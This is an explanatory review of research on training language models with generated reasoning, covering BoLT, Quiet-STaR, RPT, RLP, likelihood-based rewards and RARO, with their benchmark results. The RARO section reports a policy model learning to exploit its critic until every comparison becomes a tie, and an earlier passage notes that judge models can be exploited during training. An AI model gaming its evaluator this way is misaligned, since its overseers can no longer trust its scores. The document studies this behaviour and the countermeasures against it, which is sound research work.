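MATH scores rose over three rounds and then leveled off. When the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the MATH training questions, the gains continued into the fourth round. The models beat TinyLlama trained on the raw pages, whether it made the same number of passes over the pages or trained on the same total number of tokens. GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those from raw text, and the decline disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the models worse at understanding the everyday language of word problems.

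Some of the advantage over raw text may still come from GPT-4o-mini, because it wrote the thoughts for the first stage and a model trained on them can pass on some of GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. The improvement between rounds is harder to explain this way, because the pages stayed the same and GPT-4o-mini contributed nothing new.

In another version, Ruan and colleagues used new pages in each round and compared thoughts written by the latest model with thoughts written by a model frozen at an earlier round. The latest model's thoughts led to better results, and the gap widened in later rounds. This is the best evidence here that a model can improve by getting better at writing thoughts, without a stronger teacher to correct it, but it comes from one small model and mostly mathematical text.

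The comparison at equal training tokens also leaves out the computation needed to write the thoughts. Writing four thoughts for every passage takes roughly 18 billion tokens per round, more than the about 13 billion the model trains on. *REER-PT* (2026) describes another way to use computation to choose thoughts before training. It searches for thoughts that make the text after them easier to predict, since a fluent thought isn't necessarily useful.

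### Other texts and other thought-writers

Several groups have tried similar methods on different text. Ishibashi and colleagues had the instruction-following version of Gemma2-9B write thoughts for the base version, using 150,000 short technical texts and, separately, 150,000 passages of US court documents. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, worked at a much larger scale, training 8-billion-parameter models from scratch. They placed the generated thoughts after each document.

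In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, to insert thoughts throughout the text used to train Llama-3-8B. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues turned web pages into very long documents by inserting up to 32 thoughts into each. They measured loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The other figures below are percentages.

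| Study | Thought-writer | Model trained | Measure | Ordinary text | With thoughts | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues, technical texts | Gemma2-9B-it | Gemma2-9B | MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 67.3 | 69.1 | Source texts |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | New 8B model | MATH | 9.1 | 21.8 | Total tokens, 100 billion |
| Tan and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3-8B | Average of five reasoning tests | 10.0 | 22.2 | Total tokens, 10.5 billion |
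| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | New 300M model | Loss on web text | 3.55 | about 3.34 | Original text, 200 million tokens |

All four models that wrote thoughts had training that the student lacked. The difference is smallest in the first study, because both Gemma models have the same size and pretraining. The gain was also small there, 1.8 points with technical texts and 1.4 with court documents, although it reached about eight points on the hardest questions. Training on court documents with thoughts also led to a higher science and technology score than training on the same documents without them (68.3% versus 66.2%). The thoughts about court cases presumably contained little physics or chemistry, so the model probably learned something about reasoning as well as new facts.

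In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on thoughts written by different models. It scored 75.5% on MATH-500 after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 72.0% after learning from a 7-billion-parameter one, so a larger teacher is not always better. The smaller teacher, which had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1, was still better at mathematics than its student, scoring 83.1% on the same test.

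The same caution applies to the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on 150 times as many tokens as the new 8B model and did only slightly better on average. The 150-fold figure doesn't include the large amount of text Qwen3-8B was trained on before it wrote the thoughts.

A stronger student may gain less, or even get worse. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on thoughts generated by gpt-oss-120b, its MATH-500 score fell from 74.9% to 57.3%. Training on raw text lowered the score less, to 62.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning after the training on thoughts brought the score back to 74.6%. These results fit the view that weaker models gain mainly by learning from their teacher.

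When Kim and colleagues increased the student to 1.5 billion parameters, thoughts and rephrasings instead both lowered its loss more than they had for the smaller model. They take this as evidence that the gains don't come only from having a much better teacher. The evidence is weak, because a model trained from scratch on 200 million tokens of web text remains far behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at either size. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on its own rephrasings of a set of articles. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose by 16.6 points, compared with at most 3.5 points from repeated training on the originals. The teacher and student were the same model in this experiment, but it wrote rephrasings, not thoughts.

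### More text and more computation

Adding thoughts makes the training text two or three times as long, and a model trained on more tokens usually does better anyway. In the main comparison by Ishibashi and colleagues, the model trained on text with thoughts had more than twice as many training tokens as the model trained without them. It was still ahead when they compared the two at equal token counts during training.

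Both Wang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens equal from the start. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the model without thoughts therefore trained on about three times as many original documents. They also tested what happens when original text is scarce, using 10 billion tokens of it and a training budget of 40 billion. A model trained on the documents four times scored 4.8% on MATH, while one trained on them once with thoughts added scored 12.9%.

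Extra training on ordinary text isn't enough to explain the effect. Wang and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama model 40 billion more tokens of raw text before fine-tuning it on worked solutions. It scored 59.8% on MATH-500, the same as without the extra text, while 40 billion tokens that included thoughts raised the score to 72.0%. None of these comparisons includes the computation used to write the thoughts, which was about 20,000 GPU hours for Wang and colleagues' largest runs.

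Training on thoughts can also improve test scores simply by teaching a model to write answers in the expected format. Tan and colleagues measured only 1.2% on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B before any further training, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.0% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B after showing it five worked examples. The first figure therefore probably understates what the model could do, and part of its later improvement may come from learning the format. Format can't explain all of it, though, because after both versions had the same reinforcement learning on math problems, the version first trained on thoughts still averaged 34.8%, compared with 16.5% for the version first trained on raw text.

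The megadoc experiment avoids this problem by measuring how well a model predicts ordinary web pages with no thoughts added. With 32 generated texts per page, training on thoughts helped as much as having 1.80 times as much original data. Rephrasings by the same teacher helped as much as having 1.48 times as much. Joining all the rephrasings of a page into one long document raised that figure to 1.64, so keeping related text together closed about half of the gap between rephrasings and thoughts.

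This shows that training on thoughts can help a model even when it doesn't write any during the test. However, Kim and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best run with thoughts used about five times as many training steps as the best run with ordinary rephrasings. When they used the rephrasing settings for both, training with thoughts still gave better results, but its advantage no longer grew with the number of thoughts per page.

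### Whose thoughts are they?

The instructions given to the model that writes the thoughts rule out much of what an author might have been thinking. Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for missing background knowledge and derivations, in concise, declarative language. This recovers the missing work that is easiest to recover but leaves little room for failed attempts or changes of mind. Kim and colleagues used nearly the same instructions.

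Ishibashi and colleagues asked for something more like live thinking, with hesitation and checking. In one of their examples, a court explains why it will remove some information about two companies' bids from a published decision. Gemma wrote a thought that starts with a general appeal to confidentiality, dismisses it as too weak, and then reaches the harm to the companies' competitive position with an "Aha!" But Gemma was given the court's text, which gives both reasons in the same order. Nothing in that text indicates that the judge found the first reason too weak or had to search for the second.

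Their thought for the algebra lemma with the one-line proof does supply the missing step. It first has the wrong field, then a correction during a check of the argument. This is a useful explanation for a student, but an algebraist would probably have seen the whole argument at once.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* uses instructions that request an expert's thoughts while reading the document, rather than the author's thoughts while writing it. One document is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. The accompanying thought derives this answer by dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10, which leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900. The largest possible value of n + 10 is therefore 900, which makes n equal to 890.

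Wang and colleagues suggest that thoughts like this make difficult tokens such as "890" easier to learn. But the thought comes after the document, so the model still has to predict "890" before it reads the derivation. In Ruan and colleagues' terms, this trains only the inference direction, from text to thoughts, yet it still brought large gains.

They also tried a method closer to reconstruction, training a model to take a question and a finished response and produce the thinking that had led to the response. They then used it to write thoughts for ordinary documents. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned about as much from these thoughts as from the reader's commentary. It scored 73.8% on MATH-500 instead of 72.0%, but did worse on both programming tests, by 7.3 points on one and 0.3 on the other. If the gains came mainly from recovering the process behind a text, these thoughts should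 have had a larger advantage over the commentary.

No program checks the thoughts for errors, either. One document is about scientists rediscovering a rare pheasant pigeon in Papua New Guinea, and the thought about it includes the claim that pheasants and pigeons are usually flightless, although both can fly.

Better selection of thoughts wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to the author's. BoLT's weights move toward the model's own posterior, so the chosen thoughts contain dead ends only if the model already assigns them enough probability. A model could explain the proof about the Grothendieck constant well without inventing six failed attempts at the opposite bound. Ruan and colleagues also note that a separate thought for each passage can't capture the planning behind a long work. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) tries to address this for software by reconstructing the plan,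 the order in which a programmer might have written the files, and the use of tools. Newman found this kind of process missing from finished code, although here a model has to infer it.

Neither the work on BoLT nor any of the four studies in the table compares the thoughts with a record of what a writer did. Their controls support the more modest claim that a model learns more from a text when it comes with a good explanation, even at the same number of training tokens. The improvement between rounds of BoLT suggests that the explanation doesn't always have to come from a stronger model.

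When a model writes the thoughts behind a text it can already see, it can work backward from the text. In *ToW*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) prevented this by asking GPT-4o to reason about the next word before seeing it, then comparing its guess with the real next word. Llama3-8B scored 40.0% on GSM8K after training on text with these thoughts, compared with 17.3% after training on the same text without them, but Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. The thoughts still came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than either of the two trained on them.

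## Can a model learn to think before it predicts ordinary text?

Xu and colleagues hid the next word from GPT-4o while it wrote its thoughts. A model in training can likewise read the start of a document, write its own thought about what might come next, and then predict the real continuation. If the thought improved the prediction, training makes similar thoughts more likely. The document supplies the correct answer, so in principle researchers need neither a verifier nor a stronger model.

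### Measuring how much a thought helps

The basic reward for a thought z is

r = log p(next text | context, z) − log p(next text | context).

The invented model gave the answer 8/(3 − 8/3) a probability of 0.09. Suppose it first writes a thought in which it tries a few expressions and finds the right one, and the probability rises to 0.9. The reward is then ln(0.9/0.09), or about 2.30. If the thought instead ends with the near miss 3 × 8 + 3/8 and the probability falls to 0.03, the reward is about −1.10. If the thought only repeats the rules and the probability stays at 0.09, the reward is 0.

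As in TRICE, the logarithm gives extra weight to text that the model finds very unlikely. A thought that raises a probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gets a reward of 4.61, although the probability rises by less than 0.01. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a reward based on the plain probability if it starts with almost no chance of reaching the answer.

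### A thought after every token

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended STaR from questions with recorded answers to ordinary web pages. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical pages, and had the model write a short thought after every token.

The program writes these thoughts in parallel, because writing them one at a time would take far too long. A single pass through the layers gives a next-token prediction at every position in a document, and the program uses each prediction to start a thought at that position. It limits attention so that each thought can draw only on the text before it and on its own earlier tokens. Each further pass adds one token to every thought.

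One marker opens each thought and another closes it. The researchers initially set both to the model's internal representation of a dash, which often signals a pause in ordinary text, and then adjusted them through training.

At first the thoughts make predictions worse, because the model wasn't trained on text interrupted this way. A small additional network therefore compares the model's internal state before and after the thought and outputs a *mixing weight*, which sets how much each prediction, with and without the thought, contributes to the final one. The thoughts can have little effect early in training and more as they improve.

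Quiet-STaR's reward covers several future tokens, instead of one as in the basic reward, because the exact next word is often a matter of phrasing. It also compares each thought with the average of the other thoughts at the same position, rather than with no thought. Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards, so training reinforces the better thoughts but doesn't directly discourage the worse ones. This made training more stable, though they note it may introduce some bias.

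Without any training on the test tasks, the model's score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on C4, a more general collection of web pages, raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts helped more, although performance in several runs eventually declined.

In *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got similar gains, from 4.9% to 9.8% and from 35.4% to 45.3%. Their formula scores the model by the probability it gives to the right answer relative to the alternatives, so a rise of five points on GSM8K doesn't mean that the model solved another 5% of the problems. The model also had to answer immediately, with only its hidden thoughts to help.

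Zelikman and colleagues also let the model write an ordinary chain of thought, with a hidden thought before each token. When they took the most common answer from eight attempts, the model scored 47.7% on GSM8K questions, compared with 40.6% without the hidden thoughts. The test had only 128 questions, so the difference is about nine questions.

Averaged over all tokens, the thoughts barely improved prediction. In "the person is run-", the next token is almost certainly "ing", so thinking won't help much. Most of the improvement came on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Zelikman and colleagues also note that a perfect predictor of text would gain nothing from thoughts. A real model can benefit from them because its layers limit how much it can work out at once.

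### Paying for the thoughts

Mistral 7B took 3.2 seconds to write 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt, and 52.7 seconds when it also wrote 16-token thoughts. Huang and colleagues tried to keep the benefit while shortening the thoughts. They trained the model with 16-token thoughts, then 12, then eight. Last, they trained a version that doesn't write thoughts, rewarding it for predicting text better than the version that does.

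The scores below are averages over CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and two other tests of everyday reasoning, in percent:

| Method | Thought tokens | Seconds to first token, Mistral | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.028 | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.738 | 39.2 | 57.5 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 34.5 | 49.3 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, thoughts removed | none | 0.028 | 41.0 | 54.4 |

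Training with eight-token thoughts from the start lost most of the gain, but shortening the thoughts gradually kept much of it. The version without thoughts ran as fast as the original model. It did better than full Quiet-STaR on Mistral and about three points worse on Qwen. Deng and colleagues found something similar with multiplication: a model that first learned with written steps could later multiply without them.

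These figures probably overstate the benefit of the gradual method. Quiet-STaR used 100 training steps, and Fast Quiet-STaR added 50 more at each stage. The original models had no further training, so some of the improvement may come just from training on more mathematical text.

### Rewarding an exact match

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used much longer thoughts at far fewer positions in their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). They started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The training text was 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions. The researchers first used a smaller model to measure its uncertainty about each next token in this text, then discarded the positions where its uncertainty was low.

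At each remaining position, the model writes eight separate chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. A prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends. Otherwise it earns 0. The accuracy on new text, in percent, was:

| Method | Easier positions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting without thinking | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Thinking, before RPT | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
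| Thinking, after RPT | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before this training, thinking first left the model almost unable to predict the next token. It had learned to solve problems, not to predict how someone else's solution continues. Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% therefore comes from learning the new task. The gain of three to four points over predicting without thoughts is a fairer measure of what the thoughts contribute.

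RPT also improved reasoning somewhat. On 200 test questions with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 56.3% and the original scored 51.2%. After both had the same further reinforcement learning, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%. Dong and colleagues also trained the original on the same text with the usual prediction loss, and its score fell to 10.7%. That is a weak baseline, because ordinary training on solutions without the long reasoning probably taught the model to stop reasoning.

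### Rewarding any improvement

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) returned to the basic reward and applied it to models that had not yet been trained to reason. The model writes a thought and then predicts the next token. A second copy of the model predicts the same token without a thought, and the reward is the difference between the two log probabilities.

After each update, this second copy's parameters move a thousandth of the way toward the model's current ones. A frozen copy would fall so far behind that almost any thought would seem helpful. A copy that kept pace exactly would push the reward toward zero and, according to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, encourage degenerate strategies. The exact speed made little difference, since four settings gave average scores between 38.8% and 39.5%.

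At each chosen position, the model writes 16 thoughts, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This works even if every thought makes the prediction worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four equally likely thoughts that receive rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. One update changes their probabilities from 25% each to about 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. This raises the average reward from −0.550 to −0.528, and later updates can turn the least harmful thought into a useful one.

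RLP is also related to the marginal likelihood that TRICE maximizes. Suppose a model has two equally likely thoughts, one giving the next token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The marginal likelihood is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. RLP raises the average of the two separate logarithms, which is −1.20. This average can never exceed the log marginal likelihood, so RLP raises a lower bound on it. RLP also penalizes an unreliable mixture of thoughts more heavily than the marginal likelihood does.

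To limit computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward at one random token per document. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens of mixed reasoning questions and answers, which raised its average on math and science tests from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary training on the same amount of text reached 35.0%. A second baseline, given about as much computation as RLP, trained on 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0%. This comparison favored the baseline, because it counted generating a token as equal to training on one, although training takes about three times as much arithmetic. But generating tokens is slow on real hardware, and an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning.

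RLP doesn't need text in question-and-answer form. The average was 41.7% with 170 million tokens of academic papers and 41.6% with mathematics textbooks.

RLP's advantage over ordinary training varies more by subject than these averages suggest. In another comparison, both methods used a billion tokens of general pretraining text. Their average scores in math were nearly the same, 31.7% for RLP and 30.8% for ordinary training. The gap was wider in science, 39.7% to 32.0%, partly because ordinary training had made the model worse than it was at the start.

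A larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, improved from 42.8% to 61.3% after RLP on 250 million tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, rose from 54.1% to 78.8%. That is too little text to have taught it so many facts, so it must have become better at using or expressing what it already knew. After the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the version with RLP scored 68.1% and the version without it 65.3%. The lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 2.8, so the later training supplied most of what RLP had added.

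The small Qwen model needed long thoughts to improve. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens during training, its average score fell from 34.0% to 11.5%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens it rose to 38.9%, and with 2,048 it rose to 42.2%. Doubling the limit again made almost no difference.

They also compared RLP with RPT on the small Qwen model. With the same training text, RLP averaged 43.4% and RPT 41.7%. With computation matched instead, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%.

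The exact-match reward gives a weak model little to learn from. Suppose a thought raises the right token's probability from 1% to 5%. RLP gives that thought a reward of 1.61. Under RPT, the model has to predict the exact token, and with a 5% chance each time, all eight attempts fail about two times in three, which leaves nothing to reinforce. A model that already reasons well, like the one Dong and colleagues used, would have this problem less often. The comparison, which RLP's developers ran, is good evidence for RLP on small base models, but it doesn't show which method works better for a model that already reasons well.

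### Judging meaning, and choosing where to think

Requiring an exact match also treats a good paraphrase as a failure. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent had a model reason and then predict a whole sentence. Another model judged whether the prediction had the same meaning as the real text. Comparing the prediction with only the next sentence was too strict, because predictions sometimes covered several sentences. They therefore gave the judge a longer passage and asked whether the prediction matched its beginning.

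Their method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA, the graduate science test. Both starting scores were measured after some instruction fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't control for the extra computation, and the training data included selected math questions and answers as well as web text. After further reinforcement learning on math, the AIME lead fell from 6.6 points to 2.3, much as RLP's lead had shrunk.

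Tan and colleagues tested a similar reward in 2026, after training their student model to imitate gpt-oss-120b's thoughts. The student wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether each continuation matched the original text well enough. After the same reinforcement learning on math problems, Llama-3-8B averaged 37.9% on five reasoning tests with both stages, 34.8% without the prediction reward, and 12.0% with neither. Imitating the teacher's thoughts therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the prediction reward added about three points.

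Researchers have also tried to cut down on thinking that doesn't help. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, found that most tokens in their data were easy to predict. They used the ordinary loss for these and had the model think only at selected positions, moving from easier to harder ones during training. They also set a target length for the thoughts and shortened it over time. Their method improved on earlier language-modeling results by up to 65%, with about a fifth of the reasoning length.

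A model can learn to choose where to think when it writes code. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) trains a model to pause for short thoughts while coding, which its base model never did. On LeetCode problems, the trained model used about 306 tokens of reasoning, 23 of them in the middle of the code, compared with 441 for a model that did all its thinking first. However, that training relied on checkable results rather than the prediction of existing text. For ordinary text, *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) still calls for a training objective that reserves long thoughts for difficult passages.

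### What the reward selects

A token can be hard to predict even when thinking wouldn't help. Suppose a biography is about to give someone's month of birth, and the model has no information about it, so it gives each month a probability of 1/12. If a thought raises July's probability to 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other months, the reward is 2.38 when the month is July and about −2.22 when it is any other month. The average reward is about −1.83, so over many biographies RLP discourages confident guesses that have no basis.

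Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize, RPT's reward does not penalize wrong guesses, so guessing an unknown month earns 1/12 on average. Selecting positions where the model is uncertain can make this worse, because these include names and dates it doesn't know as well as difficult steps in a proof.

Like the ordinary prediction loss, both rewards depend on what the text contains, whether or not it is true. If a pupil has written 7 × 8 = 54, the model loses reward for a thought that correctly reaches 56. Training therefore rewards sound reasoning only if most of the text is correct.

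A thought can help a model predict text without resembling anything the author was thinking. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a page about magnesium nitride breaks off at "can be". The model starts to write out the equation for magnesium reacting with nitrogen, which helps it predict that the next words are about heating the metal. In another, the model generates the thought "to be the more difficult" just before the real text, "trickiest for students". This thought nearly paraphrases the continuation and contains no reasoning. Dong and colleagues' model, given the words "we can go over some", lists common phrases that might follow, such as "examples" and "steps". These are a reader's guesses about wording, which the author would not have needed.

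The reward depends on how well the model predicts after the whole thought, so a thought can include five failed attempts at the 24 puzzle and still get full reward if the sixth works. But the search has to fit inside the thought, and a limit of 2,048 tokens is enough for the puzzle but not for the search behind the bound on the Grothendieck constant. If no thought of that length makes the next line of a paper more likely, all the thoughts get about the same reward, and the model learns almost nothing from that line about how to reach it.

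## What can be done when no program can check an expert's answer?

People have published many good answers to specific questions, including legal advice, medical explanations and reviews of research. These answers are more promising training material than an average web page, but no program can mark a new answer to the same question right or wrong. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls data *unverifiable* if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check an answer. Its main example is long mathematical proofs.

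Comparing the model's answer with the expert's word for word fails when a good answer can be written in more than one way. Even a short answer can take several forms. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 8/5 and 1.6. A programmer can write a rule for converting fractions to decimals, but not for recognizing every good way to advise a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. Two lawyers could give equally good advice without sharing a sentence. Another model could judge whether two answers agree, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the judge must be strong, takes extra memory, and can be exploited by the model in training.

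### Scoring the expert's answer

Instead of judging the model's answer, a program can measure how well the model's reasoning prepares it for the expert's. The model reads a question x and writes reasoning z. The program then adds the expert's answer y* and looks up the probability the model gives it:

r = p(y* | x, z).

This resembles the rewards for predicting ordinary text, except that the text now answers a question.

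Suppose that after some reasoning, a model writes "8/5" 60% of the time and "1.6" the other 40%. If the expert wrote "8/5", an exact-match check would give an average reward of 0.6. Zhou and colleagues compute the same 0.6 directly from the model's probabilities, which avoids the noise of sampling answers. But their reward keeps the flaw of exact matching, because both answers are correct and the model should get 1.

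In their experiments, models could still learn from one reference answer per question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, their method raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate verifier model instead raised it to 47.0%.

Tang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, which, as with RLP, gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. They tighten the bound by sampling several rationales and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the earlier example of two equally likely thoughts, using two samples instead of one raises the bound from −1.20 to −0.95, closer to the true value of −0.69. On math problems with checkable answers, their method worked about as well as reinforcement learning with a verifier.

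Each update in Tang and colleagues' method makes useful reasoning more likely and makes the expert's answer more likely after whatever reasoning the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the second effect teaches bad habits. If the model's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the correct answer is 6, the update still trains the model to write 6 after concluding 7. In Zhou and colleagues' method, this part of the update is smaller when the reasoning makes the correct answer less probable, so the flawed reasoning would have little effect.

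Researchers still use rewards of this kind. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log probability of the reference answer as the reward because a right-or-wrong reward gives a model little information about its attempts.

### Why long answers are harder

The probability of a whole answer shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Reasoning that made every token 10% more probable would multiply the answer's probability by almost 200 million, but a reward equal to that probability would still be practically zero. Using the logarithm as the reward avoids this problem, because the same improvement raises it by about 19.

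*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* tests both rewards on about 50,000 mathematical proofs, using models with 3 billion parameters. It measures *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, on new proofs. Llama's perplexity started at 3.62 and stayed there when the reward was the plain probability. With the log probability, it fell to 3.04, the same as after ordinary imitation without reasoning. The reasoning also shrank from 474 tokens to nine, including formatting, as the model learned to skip it and imitate the proof.

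On math problems with short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first but then recovered. Llama's accuracy reached 43.3% when the reward was the log probability of the reference answer and 42.7% when it was a right-or-wrong score. The paper has no complete explanation for why the reasoning recovered on these problems but not on proofs. Before training, longer reasoning tended to come with a lower probability for the reference answer, which would push the model toward shorter reasoning. A long answer may also give the model enough room to do the work internally as it writes. And because a proof already contains many steps, separate reasoning adds less to it than to a single number. When the researchers penalized short reasoning, the model kept writing out its reasoning but predicted the proofs less well.

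Tang and colleagues trained their model for about ten times as long and eventually beat imitation on proofs. But they measured how well the model predicted the reference proofs, not whether its own proofs were correct.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied the idea to fiction and asked people to judge the results. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 30 books published in 2024 or later. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model then predicts the real next chapter with and without the plan, and the reward depends on how much the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity. Because the copy never changes, this method can't train a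 model to write the expert's text after a bad plan.

Plans from the trained model improved prediction only slightly, lowering perplexity by an average of 0.6% for historical fiction and 1.7% for science fiction. Gurung and Lapata therefore gave partial rewards for improvements as small as 0.05%. Readers who worked in creative writing still tended to prefer the resulting chapters. From their choices, the researchers estimated a 76.5% chance that a reader would prefer a chapter written from a plan from the trained model to one written without a plan. The chance rose to 90% against chapters from a model trained to imitate the books directly, but that model had overfitted and often repeated itself.

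These figures come from only 20 comparisons per pair of methods. The correlation between the improvement in perplexity and readers' preferences was 0.33, so the reward is at best a rough guide to quality. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything a model wrote.

### A critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, don't use the probability of the expert's answer at all. In their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), one model plays two roles. As the *policy*, it reads a question, reasons and writes an answer. As the *critic*, it sees the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer, but not the policy's reasoning. The critic reasons about the two answers, then picks one or declares a tie. For math problems, the rewards are:

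| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie unless it assigns one answer more than a 55% probability of being the expert's. A tie gives the policy more than the 0.5 it would average if the critic guessed at random. An answer that differs from the expert's but is just as good can therefore be rewarded, which exact matching wouldn't allow. A wrong answer that never ties gets a higher average reward than one that reliably ties only if the critic mistakes it for the expert's more than 60% of the time.

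The method comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. Cai and colleagues start from the marginal likelihood of the expert's answers, which they can't compute directly. They show that they can instead adjust a reward r for an answer a to a question q, in proportion to

(average of ∇r(a, q) over the expert's answers) − (average of ∇r(a, q) over the policy's answers).

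This update raises the reward for answers like the expert's and lowers it for answers like the policy's. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the two steps alternate. If the policy's answers had the same distribution as the expert's, the two averages would cancel.

The derivation covers a critic that looks at one answer at a time. In practice, such a critic has to guess once the policy becomes good, which makes the rewards noisy. Cai and colleagues therefore added the paired comparison and the tie, which the derivation doesn't cover.

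The policy can also learn to exploit the critic. It cycled through tricks that the critic had once learned to detect but no longer could, until the critic labeled every comparison a tie. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues take half of the critic's comparisons from a store of the policy's past answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, removing this store lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, removing the critic's reasoning lowered it to 35.9%, and removing the option to declare a tie lowered it to 38.6%.

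The critic's tie rate settled at about 70%. The policy got far fewer than 70% of new problems right, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on the 24 puzzle with numbers up to 50 (which they call Countdown), on DeepMath, a large collection of varied math problems, and on writing poems to a prompt. They compared it with several other methods. In preference training, the model learns from pairs in which the expert's answer counts as better than its own. The likelihood reward is based on the probability of the expert's answer, and training with a verifier shows what a perfect check would achieve. Accuracy in percent, and the percentage of poems that the judge preferred to the expert's, were:

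| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Preference training | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
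| Training with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | none exists |

The "expert" answers to the Countdown puzzles came from GPT-5, and Cai and colleagues dropped every puzzle it couldn't solve. The DeepMath answers contained just the final results, because the researchers discarded the reasoning that came with them. Only the poetry answers were finished human work. They were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to fit them afterward.

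The Countdown result is therefore good evidence that a model can develop a search method from answers that don't show one. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, the trained model lists 19 failed attempts before it finds 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. It wrongly labels some of the failures "too low", including one that equals 50, and repeats several others. The search needs many tokens. With 256, RARO solved only 33.1% of puzzles, fewer than the imitation model, but with 4,096 it solved 61.3%. The imitation model scored 40.7% at every length, presumably because it had learned to answer immediately.

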